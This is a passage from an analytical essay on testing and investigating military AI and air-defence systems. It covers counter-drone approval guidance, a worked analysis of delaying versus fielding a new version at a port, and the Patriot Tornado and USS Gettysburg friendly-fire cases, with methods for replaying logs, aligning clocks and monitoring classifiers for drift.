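Hegseth applied it to drone defence in a memo in late September and issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the military's work against drones.

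The correction mostly concerns the role of lawyers. It removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. It also deletes a line saying this deputy would help coordinate a fielding review. The deletion does not show that Hegseth abolished the review, and none of the changes Vincent describes alters a test requirement.

Recording the drawbacks of delay is a good idea because people who approve weapons can otherwise avoid blame by waiting. But officials should record the risk of approval in the same way, because an official who must explain every refusal but no approvals has a reason to approve a doubtful system.

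The port example shows how the two risks can be compared. Suppose the port keeps the old version for 40 days while it waits for a better model. If there is one attack a year on average, and the old version misses 5 per cent of attacks while the new version misses 4, the delay adds about a 1 in 900 chance of a missed attack. If 200 survey drones fly each day, the delay also adds about 53 false attack labels on them. Fielding the new version at once would avoid these extra errors but add about 12 false attack labels on helicopters. Because the helicopters carry people, the port should wait.

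The answer changes if the port has no defence, because waiting 40 days would then leave about a 10 per cent chance of an attack that nobody could stop. This is a strong argument for an interim approval, which lets crews use the system before testing is complete. The approval should name one version and restrict it to uses that the existing evidence supports. At the port, it might require an operator's consent for every shot and prohibit firing while a helicopter is nearby. The approval should also expire on a fixed date, because otherwise the programme has little reason to finish the tests.

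Reusing earlier results can save time with less risk if the change did not affect them. Retraining a classifier doesn't alter the missile's flight or the radar's alignment, so repeating the flight and alignment tests would waste money. Testers can also reuse earlier recordings by running the new model on them, but they can't reuse the old model's scores. They also can't reuse a system's results from a desert base if its next site is a busy harbour.

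Critics of the Department's approach worry that the pressure for speed will weaken these distinctions. On 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to Military Times. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that responsible AI should count as the same thing as operationally effective AI. The Department argued similarly in its 2022 plan that trust in AI systems will speed up their adoption. This is plausible for crews, who may refuse to use a system that has misled them, but the port's 40-day wait shows that testing sometimes takes longer than commanders would like.

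The conflict is greatest for commercial language models. The Department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release. A month is a reasonable target for software that drafts reports or summarises documents, because users can check the output and go back to the old model. Automated tests on stored cases may take only hours.

A new release of a model that helps to select targets may differ from the old one in its training data, size and the way it presents explanations, so under the change procedure almost all the evidence about the model no longer counts. Crews' experience with the old release may also mislead them. At two crews a day, the 59-crew test of whether operators reject wrong recommendations would take the whole 30 days, leaving no time to analyse the results or correct faults. The manual also has no operational test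 procedure for generative AI, so testers would have to design one in the same 30 days.

The 30-day target could still work in the decision chain if it required a new model to start running beside the old one within a month, without affecting what operators see. Testers would get early data from real operations, and the old model would stay in use until the new one passed its tests. If the target means that crews must depend on the new model by day 30, programmes will have to either skip the crew tests or leave no time to act on the results.

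## Recording and investigating failures in service

Some faults will appear only after crews start using a new version, however carefully the programme tests it. An investigator then has to work out what happened from whatever the system recorded, and use the findings to write a test for later versions.

### From saved logs to a new test

Suppose the port's drone defence shoots down a surveyor's drone after an operator consents. The crew should not restart the system, because a restart may clear its memory. The investigator copies the logs from the radar, camera, classifier, operator's console, launcher and radio desk, and computes a checksum for each copy (a short code that changes if anybody alters the file). The logs are available only if the recorders were running during the incident. In 1991, US commanders left their recorders unused.

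The investigator then aligns the console's clock with the radio desk's, using the launch, which both recorded. The console logged the launch at 14:02:30.0, and the radio desk's recording picked up the bang at 14:02:28.2. The desk is 340 metres from the launcher, so the sound took about a second to arrive, and the launch happened at 14:02:27.2 by the radio clock. That clock is therefore 2.8 seconds behind the console's. On the recording, the surveyor calls at 14:02:27.1 to say that the drone is his, which is 14:02:29.9 by the console's clock. The console log shows that the operator consented at 14:02:28.0, so the call came 1.9 seconds after consent. The uncorrected times put the call before consent, which would make it seem that the operator had ignored a warning.

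An event timed by two clocks shows how far apart they are, and another from several hours earlier shows whether the difference is growing. The timeline should give the source and uncertainty of each time. If the investigator could align these clocks only to within two seconds, nobody could tell whether the call came before the consent. The timeline should also distinguish when information reached the computer from when it appeared on the screen.

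To reproduce the fault, the investigator feeds the recorded data to the same software on the same kind of computer. If the fault reappears, removing one condition at a time shows which conditions are necessary for it. If it doesn't, the replay has probably left something out. The Patriot fault at Dhahran, for example, depended on the computer having run for 100 hours, so a freshly started computer would have tracked the Scud in a replay of the last minute before the attack. The investigator therefore also needs records of the running time, temperature, processor load and settings.

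Investigators next compare the behaviour with the specification to determine whether the failure came from a defect or a missing requirement. If the specification told the software to reject drones with a registered transmitter, and the software ignored this drone's transmitter, programmers need to correct a defect. If the surveyor's transmitter had failed and the specification never covered that case, the software may have done what its buyers asked for. Someone then has to write the missing requirement before programmers change the code.

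Finally, the investigator confirms that the faulty version fails on the recording, then adds the recording to the regression tests. A correction might work only for that one flight, so testers should also vary the distance, speed, light and running time. If the component is a trained model, they should withhold some of these variations from the developer.

### Asking why each decision seemed right

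This procedure can find a software fault without explaining why people relied on the software. Causal analysis based on system theory (CAST), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, addresses that question. Analysts use it after an accident, starting, as in STPA, with a diagram of who controls what. They ask what each person or organisation in the diagram was supposed to prevent, what information they had, and why their actions seemed right at the time. The analysts work upwards from the equipment to the highest headquarters, then examine communication between the levels and changes over time.

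*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, applies CAST to the March 2003 accident in which a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The table summarises part of the analysis.

| Who | What they apparently believed | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | They were firing at an anti-radiation missile, and encrypted IFF would identify any friendly aircraft | A data link, the unencrypted IFF codes, and missile criteria suited to Iraq |
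| Tornado crew | Their IFF was working | A cockpit warning of a power failure in the IFF equipment |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Possibly, that IFF would make up for the battery's missing link | A direct connection to the battery |
| British air wing | The IFF check before take-off was enough | A working check of replies in flight |
| Combined headquarters in Qatar | Ground checks of IFF were enough | Adequate rules for aircraft flying near missile batteries |

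An investigator looking for a single root cause might stop at the Tornado's IFF, because a valid reply would have prevented the shot. A better cockpit warning would be worthwhile, but the same battery could still fire on another aircraft with a silent transponder. One looking for operator error might blame only the Patriot crew, although the British board of inquiry found no fault with them.

Patriot's software apparently applied its criteria as written. The Tornado's descent towards its base matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which was broad because Patriot has to recognise such missiles anywhere in the world. Investigators searching for a coding error would therefore have missed the problem, which was a requirement that did not suit the theatre.

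CAST also highlights the late delivery of the battery's communications equipment. The equipment was still on its way from the United States, and commanders knowingly let the battery operate without it to protect troops from missiles. Without the data link, the crew could not see the wider air picture and had no easy way to get the unencrypted IFF codes. Headquarters also had no quick way to send narrower missile criteria, though McCarthy points out that it could have passed them on by voice through a neighbouring battery. The late delivery weakened three safeguards that might have looked independent. Testers can check for such dependencies by disconnecting the link before a trial and seeing which other safeguards fail.

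CAST's own contribution is less clear. The British board had already listed the missile criteria, the training, the missing communications link and the aircraft's route among the causes. McCarthy arranged these by level of command and raised further questions, such as why no unit reported that the Tornado was not answering IFF. He relied on published findings, and he states every belief in the table as fact except the battalion's, which he presents as a possibility. Interviews soon after the accident would be better evidence of those beliefs.

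Hindsight also makes failures harder to investigate, because somebody who knows that the object was a Tornado can easily pick out the clue that would have revealed it. McCarthy recommends training crews to identify targets independently of the software, but he does not show that they could do it in time. The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley said they had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the recommendation is far more realistic if crews have a minute. Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by reconstructing what the crew's screen showed, second by second, and showing it to other crews who don't know the outcome. If most of those crews also fire, blaming the original crew does little to explain the failure.

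The result of a CAST analysis also depends on which people and organisations the analyst includes. McCarthy's diagram ends at the wartime headquarters and leaves out the people who developed, tested and accepted Patriot. It therefore misses the Army's untested assumption, which Hawley criticised, that operators would catch misclassifications. CAST also doesn't measure how much each factor contributed, so it doesn't show which recommendations to fund first.

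### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected from the first jet just before a missile destroyed it. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

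The Navy released its investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group of ships, and "forceful backup" (crew members firmly challenging a mistake). The summary does not mention equipment, but the 152-page investigation does, according to press accounts, so anyone who reads only the summary will miss much of the explanation.

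The table combines details from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

| Way to recognise a friendly jet | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults during the deployment, including out-of-date replies on the display |
| Link 16, a radio network for sharing positions and tracks | Degraded for weeks, and down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. |
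| The cruiser's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the launches, while a helicopter landed |
| A radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| Knowledge of who was flying | Observers on the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft had landed |

The cruiser fired at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Universal Time), more than two hours after the long Link 16 outage ended, so the outage alone can't explain the shots. The War Zone puts the first shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time. Countries around the Red Sea were two or three hours ahead of Universal Time, so 11:25 p.m. Zulu was 1:25 or 2:25 a.m. there. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, but an investigator who merged the two accounts without checking the time zones could put events in the wrong order.

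IFF replies also sometimes failed to match the tracks in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships. Published accounts report that the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that the ship then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night. The accounts don't establish that a failed match made either jet look as if it had not replied.

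According to The Washington Times (2025), the crew in the cruiser's combat information centre changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Suppose a missile never replies to IFF and a working system gets no reply from 1 in 100 friendly aircraft. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that an object is a missile by 100. If a faulty system gets no reply from half of friendly aircraft, a missing reply only doubles those odds. Operators who thought the system worked would therefore have treated very weak evidence as strong.

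The crew also had little practice with the rest of the group. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns.

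Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025). They also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shots. Even if they did, that information was spread over several ships and may not have been on the captain's screen. Investigators accepted that he had "low situational awareness" and that some of the earlier decisions constraining him were beyond his control. A CAST analyst would then ask which facts reached him, when, and in what form.

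Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Both missiles had launched within about a minute, so an order after two minutes would have been too late to prevent the second launch, but it could still have protected the third jet. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The two accounts may describe different people on different radio channels, and recordings with synchronized clocks should show who said what and when.

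Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The operators had reason to trust it if nobody had told them it was faulty. To test for this, evaluators could disable part of the IFF system just before a shift change, then check whether the next crew finds out and whether its members treat missing replies differently.

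The Navy relieved the captain about a month after the shootdown, but replacing one captain would not fix the software on other ships. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting the Aegis combat system.

Three months after the shootdown, the Navy tested Aegis on another cruiser, USS Chosin. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports that exercises in which Chosin and a destroyer shared tracks revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. These results support testing the connections between ships as well as the crews, though they do not show that Chosin had the same fault as Gettysburg.

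### Replaying a learned component

None of these accounts mentions a learned component in the Gettysburg's misidentification of the jets. If a trained classifier had labelled them, investigators would have needed more records.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters, threshold and input software, each with a checksum | Which classifier produced the label? |
| Raw sensor data, and a list of the images that the system processed | What did the classifier receive? |
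| Detections, tracks and scores | Which step made the first error? |
| The operator's screen and actions | What could the operator see before deciding? |

Raw images take up most of the storage. If the port's camera produces 20 images a second of 2 megabytes each, it fills about 3.5 terabytes a day, or 104 terabytes in 30 days. The port could keep the last two days and permanently save ten minutes around each hostile label, at 24 gigabytes each. Scores and tracks are much smaller. With 40 tracks, 20 updates a second and 200 bytes per update, they take about 14 gigabytes a day, so the port can keep all of them. Compressing the images saves space but may change the classifier's outputs, so testers should first compare those outputs on raw and compressed copies.

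Investigators first check whether the model gives the same score in replay as in the log. If the log has 0.91 and the replay gives 0.62, they probably have the wrong model, settings or input. Even with the right ones, scores can differ slightly because a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. These small differences matter when a score is close to the threshold. Replay can hide a timing fault if it processes images that the original system discarded because it was busy.

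Investigators can then change the inputs one at a time and in combination. Suppose the classifier uses a drone's picture and speed, and gives a surveyor's drone a hostile score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.80. Masking the part of the picture that shows the camera under the drone lowers the score only to 0.88, and reducing the speed input lowers it to 0.86. Making both changes lowers it to 0.12, because either feature was enough by itself to make the drone look hostile.

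Such a result shows which inputs changed the output, but it may not give a reason that a person would recognise. It does not necessarily mean that the model mistook the camera for a bomb. The altered picture may also be unlike anything in the training data, which would make the new score hard to interpret. The result is best used as a hypothesis, which testers can check by collecting data from new flights by fast drones with and without cameras and comparing the error rates. If a written rule had classified the track as hostile, investigators could read the condition that led to the classification.

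### Near misses and drift

A near miss gives investigators much of the evidence that a fatal accident would, without the death. Examples at the port would include an operator rejecting a hostile label on a police drone, a safety monitor stopping a vehicle, and an output that arrives after its deadline but does no harm. The system should log these automatically, because crews may be too busy to report them or may fear blame. A fall in voluntary reports could mean fewer errors or less willingness to admit them.

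The second F/A-18 was a near miss, but US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that the cruiser shot down, according to Task & Purpose. Air Force Times reports that accounts aircrew shared with squadron mates later appeared on social media, and that investigators attributed the disclosures to anger that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat. The earlier IFF faults were also warnings, because each one removed a safeguard whether or not a friendly jet was nearby. A programme could set a limit, such as two IFF failures in a day, after which the ship must tell the whole group and tighten its rules for firing.

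Monitors also need to distinguish a real change from chance. In the earlier example, the port's joined system mislabels about six friendly flights a day as hostile. At that rate, chance alone will produce 14 or more such errors on about one day in 275. If the true rate doubles to 12 a day, this will happen on about one day in three. An alarm set at 14 would therefore usually detect the doubling within a few days and seldom go off by mistake. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a foggy day could cause many at once.

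Counting rare errors takes too long to show that a classifier is getting worse. If a classifier labels a helicopter hostile once every 20 days on average, testers expect four or five of these errors in 90 days, and nine if the rate doubles. Chance could easily hide that difference. Programmes therefore also watch for drift, a change in the live data that may make the model less accurate. Warning signs include darker images, smaller objects, more scores near the threshold, and more inputs outside the valid domain.

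None of these signs measures errors directly. A new paint scheme on the port's cranes might change the images without affecting any labels. If the police buy the same model of drone that attackers use, every picture may look familiar even though its correct label has changed. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of tracks against flight records. Checking only the labels that operators rejected would miss cases where the classifier and the operator made the same mistake.

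### What outsiders can learn

The Gettysburg investigation was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released together, according to Breaking Defense. The public version omits names, punishments and many conclusions. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how IFF fails could help an enemy. But it means outsiders must rely on the Navy's assurance that it has corrected the fault. The test office's findings on the effectiveness of one recent Aegis version are also classified.

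CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the Army's report on a drone strike in Kuwait, the deadliest attack on US forces since the start of the Iran war. The report is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. It defends the Army's handling of the attack after criticism from the families of soldiers killed. The redactions make it harder for those families to check the Army's reasoning.

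War can also prevent investigators from getting the evidence. An attack may destroy the recorder, and a crew still under fire may have to restart its system and lose the logs. Sending the logs elsewhere helps only while the network works, and a broken network may be part of the failure. The British board had the Tornado's flight recorder but no direct record of an IFF fault, so it had to deduce that the aircraft's IFF had failed.
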